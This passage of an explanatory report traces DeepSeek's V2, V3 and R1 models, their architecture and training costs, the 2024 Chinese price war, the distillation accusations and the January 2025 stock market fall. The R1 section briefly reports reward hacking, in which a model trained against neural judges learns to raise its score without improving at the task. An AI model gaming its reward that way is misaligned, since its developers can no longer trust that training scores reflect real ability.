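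V2 had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion of them, about 9 percent, on any one token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's own staff (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) put the computation needed to train V2 at 155 billion operations per token. That was about 40 percent of the 394 billion needed for a dense model with 72 billion parameters, less than a third as many as V2 had.

All 236 billion parameters still have to be in memory, though, because the next token may need any of them. DeepSeek saved memory elsewhere, with **multi-head latent attention**.

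In standard attention, the model turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it takes in. It does this in many parallel "heads," each with its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can pick up different relationships in the text.

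The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of calculating them again. The cache grows with every token. Zhao and colleagues explain that reading from memory, rather than calculating, then becomes the main limit on how fast a model can generate text.

Latent attention makes the cache smaller by storing a compressed version:

1. The model multiplies a token's internal list of numbers by a matrix that shrinks it to a much shorter list, *c*. It stores *c* instead of the full keys and values.
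2. Another matrix, *W*, can expand *c* into a head's key, *Wc*. A similar matrix gives the value.
3. When generating text, the model doesn't have to do this expansion. It needs only the match between a query *q* and the key, *q* · (*Wc*), and this equals (*Wᵀq*) · *c*, where *Wᵀ* is *W* with its rows and columns swapped. So it can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored *c*. A similar shortcut works for the values.

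The usual way to record a token's position is to rotate its queries and keys by an amount that depends on that position, but this interferes with the shortcut in step 3. DeepSeek's engineers therefore put the position in a separate small key, shared by all heads, and stored that key as well.

For each token in each layer, V2 stores *c*, which is four times as long as one head's key, and a position key half as long as one head's key, for a total of 4.5 key-lengths. A standard model with 32 heads stores 32 keys and 32 values, or 64 key-lengths. Latent attention would cut that cache to about 7 percent of its size.

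DeepSeek reported that latent attention did better than the standard kind. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, since its compressed memory can hold less information. They suspect that the gain comes from handling position separately, but DeepSeek hadn't published an experiment that would isolate that effect. Liang told Waves that the idea for latent attention came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention methods had developed, and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

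The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model* reports that, by DeepSeek's figures, V2 cost 42.5 percent less to train than the company's previous large model, a dense one with 67 billion parameters. DeepSeek also reported that V2's cache was 93.3 percent smaller and that it could generate up to 5.76 times as much text in the same time. Memory that used to hold one long conversation can therefore hold about 15, so a server can answer many more users at once. V2 was about level with GPT-4 in Chinese but weaker at reasoning than GPT-4 or Ernie 4.0, the best model of the Chinese search company Baidu.

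### Seventeen days in May

DeepSeek charged 1 yuan ($0.14) per million input tokens for V2 and 2 yuan ($0.28) per million output tokens. Baidu was charging 120 yuan for the same amount of output from a version of Ernie 4.0. Waves put V2's cost at about one-seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's, and people in the industry began calling DeepSeek the "Pinduoduo of AI," after a Chinese online store known for low prices.

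Other companies changed their prices within days. The dates and amounts in the table come from KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, Zheng's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (2024), and Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024). Prices are per million tokens.

| Date (2024) | Company | New price |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | DeepSeek | V2 at 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output |
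| May 11 | Zhipu, a start-up | GLM-3-Turbo cut from 5 yuan to 1 yuan |
| May 15 | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Doubao Pro launched at 0.8 yuan |
| May 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| May 21, four hours later | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite made free |
| May 22 | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite made free; Hunyuan-Pro cut by 70 percent; Hunyuan-Standard cut by almost 88 percent for input and 50 percent for output |
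| May 22 | iFlytek | Spark Lite made free; the top Spark model priced at 21 yuan |

Some of the most dramatic price cuts were on lesser models. Baidu gave away two light versions of Ernie, and iFlytek's top model still cost many times as much as V2. Liang complained that Zhipu had cut the price of an entry-level product while its models comparable to V2 remained expensive. He thought ByteDance was the first to really follow DeepSeek, and that its move made the other large companies cut prices too.

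Liang said he hadn't meant to start a price war. DeepSeek had set V2's price by adding a small margin to what the model cost to run, he told Waves, and he was very surprised that everyone was so sensitive about price. He said the lab had "accidentally" become a catfish, meaning a newcomer that stirs up its competitors. The price was low, he said, because research on the next model's design had reduced costs and because he thought AI should be affordable for everyone.

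His claim to a small margin seems to conflict with KrASIA's report that High-Flyer could earn up to $35.40 an hour from each server at peak use, with a gross margin above 70 percent. They could both be true if the servers were often idle. At a 70 percent margin, costs are 30 percent of peak revenue. If a server costs the same whether it's busy or not, the margin falls to 40 percent at half the peak revenue and to zero at 30 percent. Gross margin also excludes research and, usually, the cost of training the model. Either way, DeepSeek was charging more for V2 than it cost to run.

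### Why the others followed

The price war had other possible causes besides DeepSeek. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024), a Chinese business report of May 16, credited ByteDance with starting it. ByteDance said its price was more than 99 percent below the industry average. In *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models*, Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters that the Alibaba and Baidu cuts were part of a cloud computing price war already under way. Prices of AI models had also been falling since 2023, though more gradually. Lim describes drastic discounts as a standard tactic of big Chinese companies in industries from online shopping to electric cars.

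The connection between DeepSeek and ByteDance is the hardest to establish. Nine days was too short for ByteDance to prepare its launch of nine models, but long enough to change a price, and its 0.8 yuan was just below DeepSeek's 1 yuan. ByteDance's own explanation, given by Tan Dai, the head of its cloud unit, was that the company had cut costs through model design and better scheduling of its computers, and that heavy use improves a model and lowers the cost of each answer (TechNode, 2024). The connection between ByteDance and Alibaba is better documented, since Caixin Global (2024) described Alibaba's cut as a response to ByteDance. V2 probably triggered the price war, but the industry was already ready for one.

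The large companies had commercial reasons to join in. They used AI models to promote their cloud services, so selling a model at a loss could bring in a customer for storage and computing. Baidu wasn't giving up much revenue, since AI models and related services provided only 6.9 percent of its cloud revenue, according to figures Caixin Global published that June. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social-media company Sina Weibo, told Zheng's newspaper that when one internet company cuts prices, the others have to follow or risk falling behind. He thought they had to because their models had become so similar that little kept customers from switching.

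Liang believed that the large companies were selling at a loss, because their models cost much more to run than his. Anonymous sources later told Jiemian News that ByteDance's Doubao models still had positive gross margins after the cuts, and that a newer version had a gross margin of 50 percent. That casts some doubt on Liang's view, but it doesn't settle whether Alibaba or Baidu lost money.

Some start-ups stayed out of the price war. Lee Kai-Fu, head of the start-up 01.AI, kept his newest large model at 20 yuan per million tokens and said price wars cause losses on all sides. Another start-up, Moonshot AI, experimented with letting users leave tips. Neither had a large cloud business to make up for low model prices. Fu Sheng, head of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, said start-ups without one would have to find another way to make money.

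For the companies that did cut prices, the situation resembled a coordination trap, with revenue at stake instead of safety. All of them might have earned more if nobody had cut, but each risked losing customers if it alone held out. A lab that isn't seeking profit can start this kind of race among firms that are, as DeepSeek helped to do, because they have to respond to its prices whatever its motives.

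It was a race on price, however, and the reports from May 2024 describe lost revenue, not skipped safety tests or hurried releases. Customers gained from the cuts, at least at first. Liang told Waves that he didn't much care that ByteDance had followed him, since selling cloud services had never been DeepSeek's main goal.

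## How V3 and R1 were built and released, December 2024 to January 2025

V2 made DeepSeek known in China, mostly for its low prices. Its next two models came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek released V3, a general chat model, on December 26, 2024, and R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, on January 20, 2025. Both came with open weights and detailed papers, so outsiders know far more about how DeepSeek built them than about how OpenAI built its models. But people still disagree about how much V3 and R1 cost and how much DeepSeek took from OpenAI. Those disputes affect whether DeepSeek seems to have chosen its own direction or chased a rival.

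### Training V3 on restricted chips

V3 has 671 billion parameters, almost three times as many as V2, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and kept V2's mixture of experts and latent attention. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 generally beat other open models and was about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It knew fewer facts in English than those two and was slightly worse than Claude at software engineering.

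The engineers used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China after the United States restricted exports of its best chips in 2022, and a year later the United States blocked the H800 too. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the H800 has the same computing power as the H100, the full version, but a slower connection to other chips. The slower connection is a handicap for a mixture of experts, whose tokens have to travel between chips. For V3, moving the data would have taken about as long as calculating with it.

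DeepSeek's engineers kept the chips working through most of the delay from moving data between them, using a schedule called DualPipe. It feeds work into the chain of chips from both ends, so a chip can process one batch while data for another is in transit. The engineers also sent each token to at most four servers of eight chips each.

DeepSeek also saved time by doing most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit ones labs commonly train with. In theory this doubles the speed, and it also saves memory. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so software has to rescale a set of numbers to fit the available range before rounding them. If the set includes a very large number, such as 10,000, rescaling shrinks everything so much that 0.01 rounds to zero. DeepSeek therefore rescaled numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an outlier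 could reduce precision only within its own group.

Adding up the products caused another problem, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it sums 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 percent. The engineers therefore moved each running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the method's prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error from 16-bit training.

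DeepSeek also found a less disruptive way to spread tokens evenly across V3's experts. V2 used a penalty for uneven use, which could make a model worse if it was too strong. V3 instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score only when choosing which experts to use. After each training step, the software lowers the adjustment for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

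V3 built so directly on V2 that it looks more like the next step in DeepSeek's own program than a response to any particular American release.

### What $5.576 million paid for

The best-known number about DeepSeek comes from a short table in the V3 report.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
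| Later training in following instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price and the total is not an amount anyone paid. The 2.788 million chip-hours take about 57 days on 2,048 chips.

The number of hours is believable, and DeepSeek didn't need hidden chips to finish the run in that time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the hours of the main training run, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of an H800's maximum at 16-bit precision and a sixth of its maximum at 8-bit.

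But the total covers only that run. The engineers stated in the report that it excluded earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out:

- salaries
- collecting and preparing the text
- chips that stood idle or did other work
- running the finished model for users
- probably the training of an early R1-type model, whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3 (R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, took 20 times as many chip-hours as V3's later training)

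SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent much more, about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them. It believed DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. TechSpot reports that SemiAnalysis put the total at around 50,000 chips of the same generation, on which DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million. If the 20,000 H800s and H100s had been available for a full year, they would have supplied 175 million chip-hours. V3's final run would have used 1.6 percent of that, leaving plenty for failed experiments.

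The larger estimate, $1.6 billion, also has weaknesses. SemiAnalysis noted that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading, so not all of that sum belongs to the lab. One investment director thought High-Flyer's revenue might have exceeded $700 million in 2025, a very good year. The estimate is more than twice that, so the fund could have paid for the servers only over several years or with a lot of its owners' capital. Still, High-Flyer's older A100 cluster alone had cost a billion yuan, about $140 million, which is 25 times the famous $5.6 million figure.

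The two totals are compatible because one is the notional rent for a single training run and the other is the cost of owning and operating a GPU fleet. It is fairer to compare DeepSeek's run with an American lab's training run than with its entire budget. TechSpot reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train. On that basis, V3 was several times cheaper, which is impressive but doesn't mean that anyone with $6 million could have built it.

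### Rewards for answers a program can check

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI kept its training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. DeepSeek's researchers used questions whose answers a program could check, either by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against a set of tests. They left out mathematical proofs because these were hard to check automatically.

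They called the training procedure group relative policy optimization. In outline it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it's right and 0 if it's wrong. For R1-Zero, a smaller program also rewarded answers that kept the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections.
3. The software calculates each answer's advantage, *A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary.
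4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose there are four answers, and only the first and last are right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A right answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

If only one of the four answers is right, its advantage is about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every answer scores the average, and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. So the questions have to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

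The procedure also limits how much the model can change at once. It caps the benefit of making an answer much more likely than before and adds a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. For R1-Zero, the researchers replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

A more common procedure, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and the prediction is difficult when the model writing the answer may later correct itself. In DeepSeek's comparison on one set of mathematics problems, proximal policy optimization did almost as well after careful tuning, so the group method's main advantage was that it was simpler and needed less memory and computation.

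DeepSeek also avoided having another neural network judge the reasoning. Guo and colleagues had found that such judges are open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task.

### What R1-Zero learned

The researchers first applied this method to V3's base model, which had learned to predict text but had no training in conversation. They gave it no worked examples. They called the result R1-Zero and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its average score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7 percent.

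R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early on but became much more frequent after step 8,000 of 10,400. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both scores and answer lengths jumped. So at least some of the late improvement came from allowing longer answers.

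Guo and colleagues describe these habits as emerging on their own. That's fair for the reinforcement learning stage, because nobody showed the model how to reason. But DeepSeek had already trained the base model on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits that were rare in the base model rather than created new ones. Either way, this training was the real improvement of R1 over V3, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*.

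### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it in several stages. The table gives the scores after each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often another AI model prefers a model's answers to a reference model's.

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
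| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Base model trained on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | Base model trained on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 87.6% |

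The readable examples began as correct answers from R1-Zero. People rewrote some in a more natural style, V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were pieces of reasoning. To get them, DeepSeek had the model from the first round of reinforcement learning answer many questions and kept only the correct answers. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and translation.

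No program could check the answers to these more open tasks, so DeepSeek had to use neural judges after all. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because more training with them led to reward hacking.

The finished R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and programming contests. It scored 79.8 percent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces was 2,029, against 2,061. o1 was better at graduate-level science questions (75.7 to 71.5 percent) and much better at recalling facts (47 to 30 percent). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so small differences may not mean much. On January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

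Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper on September 17, 2025, and its supplement gave the cost of the R1 stage for the first time. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 chip-hours, creating training examples took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the 147,000 total cost $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is in addition to about $6 million for the underlying model. The $294,000 also excludes experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on its older A100 chips.

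AI companies rarely submitted major models to peer review. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand," which allows others to verify and improve its methods. But he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

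### The license, the small models and the price

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. In its release announcement, DeepSeek (2025) also permitted distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, forbade customers to use its outputs to build competing models.

DeepSeek had itself distilled R1 into six smaller models by training four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family on R1's 800,000 examples. They had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, small enough for many more people to run than R1. According to the English announcement, the two largest were on par with OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. According to the newsletter's own summary in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, those two outperformed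 o1-mini in key areas.

People could use R1 for free on DeepSeek's website and in its app. Developers who used it through the API paid $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1, at $15 and $60, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. The difference matters more for reasoning models because they produce so many output tokens. An answer with 10,000 output tokens would cost about two cents from R1 and 60 cents from o1.

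R1's release terms would suit a lab seeking recognition or one seeking customers. DeepSeek gave up some possible revenue, but it still charged for the API, and it published no figures with the release showing whether R1's price covered its costs.

### How closely R1 followed o1

| Date | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | | Publishes the group method of reinforcement learning |
| September 12, 2024 | Releases o1-preview | |
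| November 20, 2024 | | Puts R1-Lite-Preview online |
| December 5, 2024 | Releases the full o1 | |
| December 26, 2024 | | Releases V3 |
| January 20, 2025 | | Releases R1 |

DeepSeek released its own preview model 69 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, and R1 46 days after the full o1. In November, DeepSeek (2024) claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics tests, and in January it said R1 performed on par with o1.

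At least one outside test supported the November claim. The forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* found the preview about equal to o1-preview at high-school competition mathematics, but worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. DeepSeek gave everyone 50 free messages a day, while OpenAI's paying subscribers got 30 a week. *Reasoning Revealed* points out that DeepSeek also let users read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI didn't.

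OpenAI gave DeepSeek a standard to match, and o1-preview showed that long reasoning was worth pursuing. It's harder to tell whether OpenAI changed DeepSeek's pace. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning method seven months before o1-preview, so it was already working in this area. Once V3's base model was ready, R1-Zero took about 198 hours to train and R1 about 80, less than 12 days in all, which is consistent with either a long-planned project or a quick reaction to o1.

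The preview is better evidence that DeepSeek cared about being early. In November it released only a chat page and a promise that open models would follow, with no weights, paper or API. A lab that released work only when it was finished could have waited two months. The preview may have been a way to collect feedback, but it also let DeepSeek show that it was close behind OpenAI before the full o1 came out. That fits the prestige explanation fairly well, but a commercial lab would have had the same reason.

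None of this shows that DeepSeek was racing in the full sense, which would mean sacrificing some caution for speed. DeepSeek later rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, but that rating doesn't show whether the company shortened any tests to release the model sooner.

### Accusations of distillation

DeepSeek may also have caught up so fast by distilling OpenAI's models. In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of this, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). Semafor said distillation was a common technique but, in this case, a breach of OpenAI's terms. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, repeated the claim, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. But OpenAI declined to give further details, according to AIN (2025), so outsiders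 couldn't check the claim.

In documents that accompanied the Nature paper, DeepSeek's researchers answered that R1's success didn't depend on training on rivals' output, Scientific American reports. Guo and colleagues wrote in the paper's supplement that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learned from these indirectly, but said they hadn't included such material on purpose.

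R1-Zero's training gives this reply some support. The model learned from its own attempts, and a program checked the results, so that stage needed no answers from OpenAI. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't have copied it from the screen. But the statement about web pages and e-books covers only the base model. DeepSeek later trained R1 on other examples too, including some it had first assembled for V3. A lab could use a rival's answers at that point without changing R1-Zero.

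More accusations followed in February 2026. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically. On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models, but objected to labs taking a competitor's outputs in breach of its terms.

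AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports that Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 percent of the total, though its exchanges were aimed at Claude's reasoning. Anthropic published these numbers 13 months after R1 came out, and they don't establish that R1 learned from Claude.

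In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made that connection for US models in general. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they stated that DeepSeek had run organized campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. These claims directly contradict DeepSeek's account of R1. The agencies' summary gives only a combined total for the six companies, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek extracted.

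How much a few billion tokens matter depends on the stage of training in which a lab uses them. V3's main training text had 14.8 trillion tokens, so another 4 billion would add less than 0.03 percent. But R1's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, so a few billion tokens of good answers could supply that whole stage. Even far fewer can help. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to make 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

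That example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in November in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that distillation from American models had become a mainstream industrial practice in China. An American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. Three days after the Reuters article, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) sided with the American official, finding that much of China's apparent progress relied on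 capabilities taken from American models.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers also building products on Chinese open models. The Chinese developers had released those models for others to use, so this isn't the same as getting around a rival's access limits. But it's harder to describe one country's labs simply as leaders and the other's as followers when each builds on the other's work.

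### Leading and following

OpenAI had a strong reasoning model first but did not publish its method. DeepSeek worked out a method that reached a similar level and published it in enough detail for other labs to try. If DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's answers, that would be hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint in 2024 that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was one of originality versus imitation. It would suggest that catching up mattered to him more than he admitted, though it wouldn't make the engineering in V3 any less original.

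Distillation also complicates the simplest version of the coordination trap, in which rivals overtake a lab that slows down alone. If those rivals learn from the leader's outputs, they lose some of their speed when the leader slows down. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong gave a related warning that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs elsewhere. An American lab that paused could therefore keep more of its lead than it feared. Hurrying also gains a lab less than it hopes, since others can soon learn from whatever it releases.

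How far this applies to DeepSeek depends on how much it distilled, which is still disputed. The published work on V3 and R1-Zero is good evidence that DeepSeek could have kept improving its models during an American pause, though perhaps more slowly.

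## The market fall of January 2025 and how rivals and Washington responded

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday, January 20, 2025, and the stock market took a week to react. On January 21 President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture that planned to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure with backing from OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and AI shares jumped. DeepSeek's free app had 1.6 million downloads by January 25, according to data from the market tracker Appfigures cited in 鍾 (2025). By January 27 it had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

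Two Americans may have helped turn a popular app into a financial story. Jeffrey Emanuel posted an argument for selling Nvidia shares, pointing out that DeepSeek had matched the big AI companies with fewer expensive chips. Some people online called the post an important catalyst for the fall, according to a MarketWatch article reproduced in SemiWiki's *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*. On Sunday, January 26, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957.

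On Monday Nvidia's shares closed about 17 percent lower, and the company lost more market value than any company had before in one day. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) puts the loss at $589 billion, while *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee of Reuters, puts it at $593 billion. Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion, so the two figures correspond to falls of 16.86 and 16.97 percent.

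The table gives other falls that Carew and colleagues reported.

| Company | Business | Fall on January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data center equipment | 29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | 28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | 20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | 19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | 17.4% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing; Stargate backer | 13.8% |
| SoftBank | Investment; Stargate backer | 8.3% |
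| Alphabet | Google's parent | 4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing; OpenAI backer | 2.1% |

The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.1 percent. Chip, power and infrastructure companies lost more than $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). But DeepSeek also reignited a $1.3 trillion rally in Chinese shares, according to Gu's *Michael Burry trimmed some China tech bets before DeepSeek-driven rally* (2025).

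### Why investors sold chip shares

Suppliers of chips, equipment and electricity fell much further than Microsoft and Alphabet, two of their largest customers. Investors had expected AI companies to need enormous data centers. If DeepSeek could train a good model for $6 million, those companies might need fewer chips and less power. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that this could upset the expectations behind two years of rising markets. Nvidia was especially exposed because its shares traded at 56 times its earnings, a price that made sense only if profits kept growing fast.

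DeepSeek had published the $6 million figure, with caveats, alongside V3 in December, a month before the market fell, and R1 had been out for a week. Investors seem to have reacted more to the attention DeepSeek was getting than to newly available information.

Two days after the fall, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice in December. He suspected that R1 became famous partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning. DeepSeek's own preview had already done so in November, and an experimental Google model in December, but R1 was the first such model that most people saw.

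Amodei also argued that V3's cost was unsurprising. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so matching the best American models of the previous year should have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost about an eighth of theirs would have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, in line with the tens of millions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. But the argument depends on his guess about the rate, and he had an obvious reason to play down a competitor.

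### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the pessimists on the day of the fall. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that AI use would soar as the technology became more efficient and accessible (Digitopoly, *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, 2025). In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for them. Bank of America analysts applied the same idea to chatbots and AI agents (Fortune, 2025).

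The paradox holds only if AI use grows enough, as AI gets cheaper, to outweigh the computation saved on each answer. Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed for each answer by 90 percent. Total computation falls if people ask for five times as many answers, stays the same if they ask for ten times as many, and doubles if they ask for 20 times as many.

Reasoning models could also raise demand because they use more computation per question. Nvidia called R1 a perfect example of "Test Time Scaling," which means getting better answers by letting a model compute for longer. Writing 10,000 tokens takes roughly 20 times as much computation as writing 500, so long reasoning could cancel out a 20-fold saving per token even if people asked no more questions.

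Amodei gave an invented example in which a model that solves 40 percent of some set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, and one that solves 60 percent costs $100 million. A discovery that doubles training efficiency would halve both costs. A company could keep the savings, but Amodei expected it to train a better model instead, because better models are worth so much. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling."

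Each of these people had a business interest to protect. Microsoft was building data centers, Nvidia sold the chips, and Anthropic needed investors to pay for its computing. But their prediction was much better than the market's. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the fall. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it was $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia expected about $130 billion in the next quarter, while assuming no data center computing revenue from China, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes.

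That growth doesn't prove that Nadella was right about the reason. Demand for chips was already rising steeply before R1, and we can't know how much it would have grown in 2025 without R1. AI companies would also have bought more chips if each simply feared having fewer than its rivals. The figures do refute the idea that cheap training would soon leave Nvidia with too few customers.

### The rumor that High-Flyer bet on the fall

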